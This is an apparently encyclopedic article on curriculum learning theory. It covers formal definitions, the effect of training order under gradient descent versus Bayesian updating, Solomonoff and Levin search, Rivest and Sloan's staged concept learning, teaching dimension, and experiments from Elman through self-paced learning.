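# Curriculum Learning Theory: What Has Been Proved About the Order of Training, and Where the Proofs Stop

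## What a curriculum is and when the order of training can matter

Curriculum learning means training a machine learning system on examples or tasks in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard, instead of at random. The idea comes from schooling, where pupils learn arithmetic before calculus, and from animal training, where it is called shaping. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman tried it on a neural network learning a simple grammar. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the method its present name and first formal definition in *Curriculum Learning* (2009).

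A good order might let the system learn with less data or computing, or learn something that training in random order fails to teach at all. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) reviewed the previous decade's experiments and answered the question of whether curricula help with "yes, but not always". Proofs are scarcer, and *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) still described the theory as "mostly in its infancy". The theorems so far concern restricted learners and restricted targets, such as linear models, small networks and functions of a few hidden bits. They do not carry over to concepts that require an unrestricted programming language to express.

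### The 2009 definition and its successors

Bengio and colleagues start from a target distribution P of examples on which the trained learner will be judged. A number λ rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At each stage, every example z has a weight W<sub>λ</sub>(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner trains on the reweighted distribution Q<sub>λ</sub>(z) ∝ W<sub>λ</sub>(z)P(z). The sequence of distributions is a curriculum if the entropy of Q<sub>λ</sub> (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) rises from stage to stage, no example's weight ever falls, and all weights equal 1 at the end, so that the last distribution is P.

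Suppose four examples are equally likely under the target distribution. Training begins with two of them, then adds the third, then the fourth. The weights go from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1), and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits to 2 bits.

Difficulty appears nowhere in these conditions, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly left "easy" undefined. A schedule that starts with the two hardest examples and then adds the easier ones therefore satisfies the definition, although most researchers would call it an anti-curriculum, meaning one that puts the hardest material first. But many easy-to-hard schedules fail the definition. Any schedule that drops the easy examples once the learner has mastered them breaks the rule on weights. Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, sort their data into difficulty levels and move from a mixture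 that favours the easy levels to its mirror image, which favours the hard ones. The two mixtures have the same entropy, so the entropy cannot rise throughout the schedule.

Later definitions are looser. Wang and colleagues give two alongside the original. The first drops the three conditions and counts any sequence of reweightings of the target distribution as a curriculum. The second is wider still and counts any sequence of training criteria, so a network that grows during training follows a curriculum even if its data never change. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, found no consistent usage of the term in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. They proposed a graph in which each node holds a set of experience, an arrow from one node to another means "train on this before that", and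 every path ends at a single final node. In such a graph, one lesson can have several prerequisites. Most usages involve a sequence of training distributions, or an order of examples or tasks, that someone fixes in advance or the learner determines during training.

### Gradient descent and the shape of the loss

Most of the theorems concern learners that train by gradient descent. The learner has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function gives its error on each example. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so training moves the parameters a small step the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one example or a small random batch:

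θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; z),

where z is the example and η is the step size. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

A loss is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, with no valley other than the lowest. Linear regression has a convex loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many valleys, and the valley where training ends can depend on the path. For a convex loss with a single lowest point, the order of training may change how fast the learner reaches that point, but not where it is. If the last phase of training runs to convergence on such a loss, it erases the effect of the earlier phases. In one of the two settings studied in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), a curriculum gives no benefit under standard training.

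The order of training can matter more when the loss is non-convex. Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that a curriculum then works as a continuation method, which first minimises a heavily smoothed version of the loss and then follows the minimum as the smoothing is removed, in the hope of ending in a better minimum. They note in the same paper that continuation methods are not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

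### Three different things under one name

Researchers use "curriculum" to mean reordering a fixed set of examples, training temporarily on a different distribution, or putting tasks or concepts in sequence.

Pure reordering gives the learner the same examples, the same number of times, in a new sequence. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) treats this as fundamentally different from curriculum learning, which it describes as varying which examples the model sees and when. Optimisation theorists have the sharpest results on pure reordering, though none of the orders described here runs from easy to hard. Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Permutation-Based SGD*, asked whether any order beats a random shuffle when SGD minimises an average of fixed losses. For one-dimensional losses that are smooth enough, individually convex, and strongly convex on average (the average curves upwards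 everywhere by at least a fixed amount), some orders converge exponentially faster than random ones. This advantage can vanish in higher dimensions, where they construct strongly convex functions on which no sequence of orders gives exponential convergence. They also give an example with two losses, one of them non-convex, where no order improves on random shuffling in its dependence on the number of epochs. For quadratic losses, reversing the order in every second epoch provably helps. GraB, a method that picks each epoch's order from the gradients of earlier epochs, also provably beats drawing a new random order each epoch, according to *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (2023).

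In their best-known experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network for a time on a different distribution. It first learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moved on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. A gain in such a set-up may come from the order or from the extra easy data. Because their curriculum network had seen more examples than the baseline, Bengio and colleagues also ran a control that trained on both sets together. Shin and Alvarez-Melis used a stricter control, a constant mixture with the same total exposure to every difficulty level, and the easy-to-hard path still did better on the hardest level. The theorem of Abbe and colleagues falls between the two practices. Both of their learners draw on the same dataset, but the curriculum learner trains only on its rare easy examples in the first phase, so its training distribution then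 differs from the target.

A curriculum can also order tasks or concepts. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a set of games that introduce children to chess. The first has only pawns on a five-by-five board, the second adds the king, and the last is the full game. Each game has its own rules and goal, so the sequence is not just a reordering of one dataset. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies a similar approach for reasoning models, in which the learner splits a long problem into short ones, trains on those, and combines the results. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the learner can store what it learned in a form that later tasks can use.

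A theorem about one of these practices does not settle the others. Rajput and colleagues show that no order beats random for some class of losses, but they hold the dataset fixed, so a learner might still gain from easier data that the dataset lacks. Abbe and colleagues prove that starting with easy examples can save training steps, but this does not imply that reordering the hard examples among themselves would. Neither result bears on whether a learner that has mastered addition will learn multiplication sooner.

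### What a curriculum might save

A curriculum may aim to reduce any of several quantities. One is sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Another is the number of training steps, which matters when a learner has a large dataset but too little time to use it all. A third is the amount of supervision, since a math problem may be free to collect while a worked solution takes an expert an hour. For learners that look for a program or a proof among many candidates, search time also matters.

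A curriculum can reduce one of these quantities while the others stay the same or rise. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) count problems, worked solutions and computation separately. When their learner chooses which problems get a worked solution, the number of worked solutions falls from about d/ε to about d, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the class of models and ε is the tolerated error. The number of problems stays at about d/ε. Abbe and colleagues' curriculum saves steps, but their theorem assumes a dataset large enough for the rare easy examples to fill every batch of the first phase. If one example in a thousand is easy, the learner has to search about a thousand examples for each easy one it uses.

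Whether a curriculum appears to help can depend on how an evaluation counts training time. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that ignore the time spent on easier tasks from evaluations that include it, and a curriculum may do better than training without one under the first method and worse under the second. Finding a good order also takes time. Ten datasets can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, too many to train a model on each.

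### Why an ideal learner gains nothing from reordering

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior probability p(h) for each hypothesis h. After each example it multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the likelihood, the probability which that hypothesis gave to the example, and then rescales so that the total is 1. After n examples, which are independent once the hypothesis is fixed,

p(h | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(h) · p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | h) ⋯ p(xₙ | h).

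The order of the factors in a product makes no difference, so every order of the examples gives the same final beliefs.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and the learner starts with even odds. If it sees heads and then tails, its probability for "fair" falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then rises to 4/7. If it sees tails first, the probability rises to 2/3 and then falls to the same 4/7.

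The argument assumes that no example changes the meaning of another. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) explains that the updates commute because one experiment does not revise or make obsolete what another has shown. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) calls this condition exchangeability and mentions Jeffrey's rule, a way of updating on uncertain evidence, for which order generally does matter. The assumption also fails when a teacher arranges examples so that their positions carry information. The argument covers only reordering. A learner that receives different examples multiplies different likelihoods and may well end up knowing more.

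### Why gradient descent does care about order

An SGD learner keeps a single setting of its parameters, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis. Suppose the SGD learner has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Its loss on a target y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y, and a step size of 0.5 moves θ halfway to the current target. If the targets are 0 and then 1, θ stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. If they are 1 and then 0, θ moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. The same two targets therefore give different final values of θ depending on their order.

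Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general formula. For one step on loss A and one on loss B,

θ<sub>AB</sub> − θ<sub>BA</sub> = η²(H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub> − H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub>) + terms of order η³,

where θ<sub>AB</sub> is the result of taking A first, g is the gradient at the starting point and H the matrix of second derivatives there. The gap arises because the learner computes its second gradient at the place where the first step left it. With A as the target 0 and B as the target 1, g<sub>A</sub> is 0, g<sub>B</sub> is −1 and both second derivatives are 1, so the formula gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The smaller terms vanish because the losses are quadratic.

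A gap between the results of the two orders does not show which order is better, because that depends on the final loss, the one used to judge the trained model. If the learner will face both targets equally often, the best value is 0.5, and training on 0 first is better. If it will face only the target 0, the other order is better. Sweeney's criterion accounts for this by combining the gap with the gradient of the final loss, so its sign can change when that loss changes.

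More training does not close the gap by itself. With a step size of 0.5, a learner that repeats the cycle 0, 1 forever settles at 2/3 at the end of each cycle, and one that repeats 1, 0 settles at 1/3. With a step size of 0.1 the two values are about 0.526 and 0.474, and both approach 0.5 as the steps shrink. Reversing the order every second epoch, as Rajput and colleagues propose for quadratics, keeps the learner between about 0.497 and 0.503 at the end of each epoch, also with a step size of 0.1. In this example, then, order matters because the steps are large, and it would hardly matter if the learner took many tiny steps instead.

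### Which learners can gain

Order can therefore help only a learner that has limited training steps, memory, search or supervision, or one that chooses which examples it sees.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, prove a version of this for linear models that learn two skills by gradient descent. They assume that the learner trains each skill to convergence, that the two datasets never contradict each other, and that the model has room for both skills. Under these assumptions, the two orders can differ only in directions that the training data don't cover, and the difference shrinks as the data cover more of them. They conclude that a measured order effect shows which of the assumptions failed. They also find that, when the number of steps is limited, one part of the difference between training on the skills in blocks and mixing them grows in proportion to the number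 of steps, while the part that depends on order grows with the square of that number. The difference can therefore change sign during training, as it did for 72% of the random pairs of skills in their simulation, and an experiment that tests only one number of steps may miss this. The theorem applies to linear models, and the largest order effect they measured when fine-tuning language models did not hold up in two reruns.

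A learner can have both limited memory and limited search. Zhou, Nagy and Wu (2024), in *Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory*, simulate a learner that writes short programs to reproduce melodies and stores useful pieces in a library for later programs to use. An ideal learner would keep a probability for every possible library. There are far too many libraries for that, so the simulated learner keeps only one, which does not preserve everything that could be learned from past melodies. An early melody determines which pieces enter the library, and those pieces shape the limited number of candidates that the learner can try next. Across different random orders of the same 50 melodies, the resulting libraries shared only about 3% of their pieces.

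Choosing examples, unlike reordering them, can help even the ideal Bayesian learner. Suppose a threshold lies somewhere among 1,000 positions on a line, and each example shows whether one position falls above or below it. A learner that picks the positions can halve the range each time and find the threshold after ten examples. With random positions, it typically needs hundreds. Rajaraman and colleagues' learner also chooses, but it uses a different kind of information. It can easily check whether its current answer to a problem is right, and it asks for a worked solution, which is harder to obtain, only where the answer is wrong.

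## Theories of learning programs and formulas in stages before 2009

The first formal work on the order of training dealt with learners that search for a program or a logical formula. Ray Solomonoff published a paper on training sequences for machines in 1962, and another of his papers on the idea appeared in 2010. His approach rests on algorithmic probability, which he had introduced in 1960. If someone feeds random bits to a universal computer (one that can run any program), a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−L</sup>. A learner can use these probabilities to decide which programs to try first.

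### Solomonoff's conceptual jump size

Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) derives the best order of trials from a gambling problem. A gambler can place several bets, each only once, for the same prize. Bet i costs d<sub>i</sub> dollars and wins with probability p<sub>i</sub>. To spend the least on average, the gambler should always place the remaining bet with the highest p<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>i</sub> until one wins. With two bets, starting with bet 1 costs d₁ + (1 − p₁)d₂ on average, because the gambler places bet 2 only if bet 1 loses. The reverse order costs d₂ + (1 − p₂)d₁, so starting with bet 1 is cheaper exactly when p₁/d₁ is larger than p₂/d₂.

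To save time, a learner that tests programs should start with those whose probability is highest relative to the time needed to generate and test them. If a solution has probability p and takes time t to generate and test, the learner finds it in time at most about t/p, because every program tested before it takes less than t/p times that program's own probability, and the probabilities add up to at most 1.

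Solomonoff called t/p the conceptual jump size of a problem. He recalled, in a passage quoted in Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, that he had used it as a rough estimate before he met the mathematician Leonid Levin, but had no proof that any search could achieve it. His *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* (2010) describes it as an upper bound, because the machine may find a faster solution than the one its trainer had in mind.

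Suppose a 20-bit program solves a task and every trial takes the same time. The search then takes about 2<sup>20</sup> trials, or roughly a million. Now suppose that 10 of the bits form a part that solves a simpler task. If the trainer sets that task first, the learner finds the part in about 2<sup>10</sup> trials, or 1,024. Finding the other 10 bits takes about 1,024 more, for a total of about 2,000. In general, finding a program made of k parts of b bits each takes about 2<sup>kb</sup> trials in one search and k · 2<sup>b</sup> in k searches, one for each part.

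The saving depends on the learner storing the part from the first lesson and being able to call it with few or no extra bits. If the call takes 3 bits, the second search grows to about 8,000 trials, and if it takes 10, the second search is as long as the original one. A part that runs slowly also lengthens every trial that calls it. Someone also has to know in advance that the part will be useful. If the first task has no bearing on the second, the learner has used 1,024 trials on it and still needs about a million for the second.

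In notes from 1979, published as *LevinSearch79*, Solomonoff proposed steps of about this size. He would divide a large body of data into small problems, each solvable with about 10 new bits, or perhaps 20, and order them so that earlier solutions help with later ones. He thought the search would usually be infeasible unless the data were both divided and ordered this way.

His learner can also benefit from a lesson without storing a whole program, because it revises its probabilities after each solved problem. The 1986 paper gives the example of learning arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". The learner has seven symbols, three for the parts of the input and four for arithmetic operations, so the program "first input, second input, add" starts with probability 1/343. Solutions to these problems nearly always begin with the first input followed by the second, so after several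 of them the learner gives that opening a high probability. Only the operation is left to guess, and the third input, the plus sign, indicates which one it is.

Experience can greatly shorten the search for a solution. Solomonoff's 2010 paper considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has probability 10<sup>−16</sup>, which means a search of more than 300 years. If experience lets the learner describe solutions in half as many bits, the probability rises to 10<sup>−8</sup> and the search takes 100 seconds. He guessed that this halving was possible, based on how far general-purpose compressors shrink program text. According to *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he also expected cheaper computing to make training sequences easier to write, because it allows larger jumps between problems. But each doubling of computer speed adds only one bit to the jump.

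### Levin search

The t/p estimate assumes that the learner tries candidates in the right order. It cannot do this directly, because it does not know how long a program will run until it has run it, and some programs never stop. Levin published a way around this in 1973:

1. Choose a small time limit T.
2. Run every program for at most its own probability times T, and check whether it solves the task.
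3. If none does, double T and start again.

Suppose there are three programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first two run forever, and the third solves the task in 3 seconds, so t/p is 24 seconds. With T = 16, the third program gets 2 seconds and fails. With T = 32, it gets 4 seconds and succeeds. Starting from T = 1, all the rounds together take about 54 seconds.

Solomonoff gives an upper bound of 2t/p on total search time, which would be 48 seconds here. That bound holds when the last limit is just above t/p, but the last limit can be up to twice t/p, and in this example it is a third larger than t/p. A round with limit T takes at most T, and all rounds up to and including it take less than 2T. The last T is at most 2t/p, so the total time is less than 4t/p.

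If some program solves every instance of a problem, Levin search is slower than that program by at most a constant factor, regardless of instance size. But the constant is roughly 1/p, so it is about a million for a 20-bit program and 2<sup>500</sup> for a 500-bit one, which is too large for the search to be practical.

Solomonoff proved the stronger result that the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method if the probabilities already contain everything anyone knows about solving the problem. He warned that this did not solve most of artificial intelligence, since the assumption moves the difficulty into finding those probabilities. For decades nobody had a practical way to find good probabilities for programs in general. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) revisits Levin's guarantees with large language models in place of universal Turing machines, on the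 grounds that such models can encode distributions over programs.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Levin search starts every task from the same probabilities, so by itself it gains nothing from a sequence of tasks. Solomonoff proposed revising the probabilities after each success. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that a revision that suits the first problem may slow the search for a solution to the second. His own system stores solutions without committing the learner to use them. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning* (2003), Solomonoff describes Schmidhuber's system as inspired in part by his own work.

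When the learner solves a task, it freezes the successful program in memory that later programs cannot overwrite. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that add instructions to the end of the latest frozen program, and half on fresh programs, which can still copy frozen code and edit the copy. It uses Levin search for both. If the aim is one program that solves every task so far, the learner has to test fresh programs on all the tasks, but it tests extensions only on the new one, because the frozen program they extend already solves the others. The first part of a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so the learner can discover better ways to search.

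Schmidhuber states the guarantee in terms of bias-optimality. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, given any total time T<sub>max</sub>, it solves every task that has a solution with

t ≤ P · T<sub>max</sub> / n,

where P is the solution's probability and t the time needed to create and test it. In other words, it needs at most n times t/P. For his system n is a small number, such as 8, so if t/P is one hour, the search takes at most eight.

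This guarantee limits the damage from a bad sequence, since the learner always reserves half its time for fresh programs, but it does not ensure that a good sequence will help much. Earlier tasks help only if they make the next solution more probable, and the bound still includes the factor 1/P, which is separate from the constant 8 and can be astronomically large. "Optimal" therefore describes how the learner divides its time, given its probabilities and its frozen code. The trainer chooses the tasks and their order.

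Schmidhuber's system first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then took a few days to learn to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for every number of disks up to 30. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. Both sets of tasks call for recursion, where a program calls itself on a smaller case, and Schmidhuber chose the first set to teach it. The learner reused its solution to the first set to change its search probabilities, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber measured this speedup on one well-chosen sequence, and the theorem does not predict it.

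### Rivest and Sloan's lessons

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan (1988) proved a theorem whose result depends on the lessons themselves. They work in a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, in which the learner receives examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, each with a yes-or-no label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. It must do so in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, 1/ε and 1/δ.

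Valiant had given strong evidence that no learner can do this for all logical formulas of moderate size. The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers believe that they do. Rivest and Sloan get around the obstacle with a teacher who breaks the formula into pieces. Their example, simplified from US tax law, defines which people a taxpayer can claim as dependents:

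- y₁ = more than half of support from the taxpayer AND NOT filed a joint return
- y₂ = taxpayer's child OR taxpayer's parent
- y₃ = under 19 OR in college
- y₄ = low income AND y₂
- y₅ = taxpayer's child AND y₃
- y₆ = y₄ OR y₅
- y₇ = y₁ AND y₆

The teacher spends one lesson on each line. In the third lesson, for example, the learner sees random people, each labeled by whether y₃ is true of them. Every line joins two items with AND or OR, and an item is an attribute, an earlier line, or the negation of either. That leaves 182 possibilities for the first line and 650 for the seventh, or 2,772 over all seven lessons. Without lessons, the learner would have about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> seven-line programs to choose from. As in Solomonoff's example, the lessons let the learner add the possibilities for each line instead of multiplying them. Many of the programs compute the same function, and a good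 algorithm need not try them one by one, but Valiant's result makes it unlikely that any algorithm can learn every formula efficiently without lessons. With lessons, the learner's total time is polynomial in the size of the formula.

Mistakes can still accumulate. The learner knows each person's attributes exactly, but it has to compute y₂ from the formula it learned in the second lesson. If that formula is slightly wrong, the true formula for y₄ may appear to fail on some example. Rivest and Sloan therefore have the learner keep, for each line, a list of every candidate formula that fits all the data, instead of picking one. When all the candidates on a list give the same answer for a person, that answer must be correct, because the true formula is one of them. The learner discards any example on which the candidates on an earlier list give different answers, so it always learns a new line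 from correct values of the old ones.

The finished program likewise outputs "yes" or "no" when the candidates on every list agree, and "I don't know" otherwise. It never gives a wrong answer, and with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases. It can also identify which sub-concept caused an "I don't know", so the learner could ask for more help with that one.

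The lessons save computing time but may require more examples. To keep the "I don't know" answers below ε in total, each lesson has to reach an accuracy of ε/(lK), where l is the number of lines and K the number of possible formulas for a line. For the tax formula, with ε and δ both at 1%, the bound comes to about six million examples per lesson. The same kind of bound gives only about 4,600 examples in total for a learner with unlimited computing time that accepts any seven-line program consistent with its data, but that learner could give wrong answers. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner might need far fewer examples.

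The teacher supplies the sub-concepts, a correct label for every example in every lesson, and an order in which each line uses only earlier ones, but it never says which two items make up a line. Someone who can do this has already worked out the formula or something close to it. Rivest and Sloan rule out even more help, in which every example comes with the labels of all the sub-concepts at once. They also do not let the teacher change the distribution of examples, so the examples in the seventh lesson are no harder or easier than those in the first, and only the sub-concept being taught changes. Their journal version, *A formal model of hierarchical concept learning* (1994), presents the work as a general model of learning in stages.

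*Training sequences* (Angluin, Gasarch and Smith, 1989) gives a related result for unrestricted programs. As Rivest and Sloan describe it, certain computable functions that no learner could otherwise learn become learnable after the learner has learned relevant sub-concepts. This result concerns what can be learned at all, whereas Rivest and Sloan's theorem concerns the speed of learning.

### Teaching dimension

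A teacher can also help by choosing the examples. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a class of concepts as the smallest number of examples that lets a teacher single out any concept in the class. A teacher can identify a threshold on a line with two examples, one just on each side of it (Zhu, 2012, *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*). The learner that chose its own positions among 1,000 needed ten examples.

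The teaching dimension of conjunctions, rules such as "A and B and not C", is min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of features and r is the number the rule mentions. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* cites this result to show how strong optimal teaching can be. The teacher first shows two positive examples that agree only on the r relevant features, which proves that the other features are irrelevant. It then shows r negative examples, each with one relevant feature changed, to prove that each is necessary. A rule with 3 conditions among 100 features therefore takes 5 examples.

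The measure doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because an example rules out the same concepts whether it comes first or last. It also treats each concept separately, so having learned one concept doesn't reduce the number of examples counted for the next. Later work on teaching size counts the bits in the examples rather than the number of examples, which suits programs better.

Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension is exponential even for formulas of moderate size without negation. Rivest and Sloan's learner, given lessons on sub-concepts, learns such formulas in polynomial time. The results are compatible because Rivest and Sloan's teacher also labels the intermediate steps, and their learner may stay undecided about rare cases, whereas a teaching set must identify the concept exactly.

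### What these theories left out

None of these theories explains where the sequence of problems comes from. Solomonoff's 2010 paper describes two ways to write one. The trainer can start with problems that the basic instructions of the language solve easily, then set problems whose solutions combine functions the machine has already learned. Or the trainer can take a hard problem with a known solution, split the solution into simpler functions, devise a problem for each, and present the problems in reverse order. Both methods require a trainer who can already solve the problems. Alex Solomonoff, quoted in Grace Solomonoff's notes, raised this objection and asked how such a machine would learn things that nobody knows. He suggested running short searches on all available data and using any regularities found as the first lessons, but he expected this to be very slow.

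Noise also gets little attention. Schmidhuber defines a task by a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed solution, and in the simplest form of Solomonoff's system a program must reproduce the given outputs exactly. One wrong output can then rule out the right program. Solomonoff's wider theory of prediction does cover random data, and Rivest and Sloan note that their method can tolerate some noise with a weaker guarantee. But these results leave open how noise affects the value of a good order.

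The theories also depend on learners that search through explicit candidates. Conceptual jump size is defined for a list of programs with probabilities, and Rivest and Sloan's learner checks possible lines one by one. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no such list and doesn't check candidates one by one. It also has nothing like Schmidhuber's frozen memory, since each training step on a new task changes the same parameters that hold what the network learned from the old one.

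## What experiments found after 2009

The theories of staged program search do not show whether a neural network benefits from a good training order. Researchers tested this by experiment, and their results conflicted both before and after 2009.

### Starting small, and a failed replication

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. A recurrent network feeds its previous internal state back in as an extra input. Nouns and verbs in the language had to agree in number, and sentences could contain relative clauses, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". When Elman gave the network the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It could match a main verb to a distant subject but use the wrong verb form in a short clause between them.

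Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points each phase until the last had only complex ones. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well. In another version, the network saw the full language throughout, but Elman erased its memory after every three or four words in the first phase and less often in later ones. The final result was just as good, although the first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five. A network with a short memory can learn only from short sentences and fragments, so it also starts with simple material.

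Elman explained that a few factors determine which word can come next: the part of speech, the number, the kind of object a verb takes, and the depth of the clause. Simple sentences show the first three without long gaps between related words, and learning these leaves the network a much smaller space to search. But he also described a case where starting small fails, the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ. A network that does not see the input (1, 1) until late in training usually learns OR, which fits the other three inputs, and then cannot adjust its weights to fit the fourth.

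In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) failed to reproduce the benefit of starting small. They used nearly the same network and grammar, in six versions that differed in how far meaning restricted the choice of words (only dogs bark, for example). Of their 240 networks, half trained for 26 epochs on a corpus in which 75% of sentences were complex. The other half also trained for 26 epochs but spent the first 15 on simpler corpora. Starting small did not improve results in any of the six versions and was worse overall.

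They also tried settings close to Elman's, including his learning rate and small initial weights. Starting with the full language still gave a lower squared error, 0.088 against 0.107, but both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they had reached with their own settings. Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of its training settings, not because it needed a curriculum.

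Rohde and Plaut did find one case where starting small helped. They removed every link between a main clause and the clause inside it, including agreement in number, and made all sentences complex. Starting small cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. In this language the network has to remember a noun across words that tell it nothing about that noun. They argued that natural language is rarely like this, because the words in between usually carry some related information, and a recurrent network learns such short-range links first without help. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, extended the result to limited memory, and found that starting small and limiting memory both hindered learning as the language became more like English.

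### The 2009 experiments and the continuation hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues knew of this dispute. For their main experiment, with geometric shapes, they chose the learning rate and network size that worked best without a curriculum and used the same values with the curriculum, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain their result.

The network had three hidden layers and trained for up to 256 epochs of 10,000 images. It switched from the easy shapes to the general ones after 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 epochs, with 20 random starts for each switching point. Switching after 128 epochs gave the lowest error. A control network trained on both sets together did significantly worse than that, and about as well as a network that switched after 16 epochs. Training only on the easy shapes gave poor results.

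"Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009) trained a language model to rank possible next words, using 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia. In the first pass, the model saw only windows containing just the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th out of 20,000. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the curriculum gave better results only after about a billion updates.

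Bengio and colleagues offered two explanations for such gains. The simpler one is that a learner spends less time on noisy examples. They trained a linear classifier on 50 points from two overlapping groups, and its error fell from 17.1% to 16.3% when they used only points on the correct side of the ideal boundary. This shows a benefit from choosing examples, but the experiment did not test their order.

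The other explanation is that a curriculum works as a continuation method and leads the network to a better minimum. In the shape experiment, the networks with and without a curriculum both trained on the general shapes until their error on held-out images stopped improving. Their final errors differed, which suggests that they had reached different minima.

This evidence is indirect, because the definition of a curriculum does not require the loss to be smoother on easy examples than on all examples, and the experiments did not measure smoothness. Bengio and colleagues also found that the benefit was mainly lower test error for the same training error. If a curriculum only helped the network find lower points of the training loss, the training error should have fallen too.

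### Choosing examples by their current loss

Bengio and colleagues could sort their shapes because they had built the easy set themselves. In most datasets nobody knows which examples are easy. In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed letting the model decide. At each round their method minimises

r(w) + Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>(w) − (1/K) Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>

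over the parameters w and the choices v<sub>i</sub>, where f<sub>i</sub>(w) is the loss on example i, r(w) is a penalty on the parameters, and v<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the learner uses example i and 0 if it does not. Using an example adds its loss to the total and subtracts 1/K. For fixed parameters, the best choice is therefore to use exactly the examples whose loss is below 1/K. The learner alternates between choosing examples and refitting the parameters to them. It then divides K by 1.3, which raises the threshold, and continues until it uses the whole dataset.

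Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and K starts at 2. The threshold is 0.5, so the learner uses only the first example. If refitting left the losses unchanged, the second example would enter after one reduction of K, the third after three and the fourth after five. In practice the losses change with each refit, so an example's difficulty depends on which others the model has already fitted.

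Kumar and colleagues tested self-paced learning on models with hidden variables, such as a car detector that learns from photographs without being told where the car is. These models have non-convex losses. In 40 runs on grouping the nouns in a document by what they refer to, self-paced learning reached a significantly better value of the training objective in 11 and a significantly worse one in 1. On a task with DNA sequences for five proteins, it changed the test error by less than 0.1 percentage points for three proteins and lowered it by 0.6 points for another. For the remaining protein, the error fell from 35.4% to 30.8% because the standard algorithm had become stuck in a bad minimum. The continuation hypothesis would predict this pattern of little gain in most cases and a large gain where ordinary training gets stuck. Self-paced learning took about 50% longer on the DNA task.

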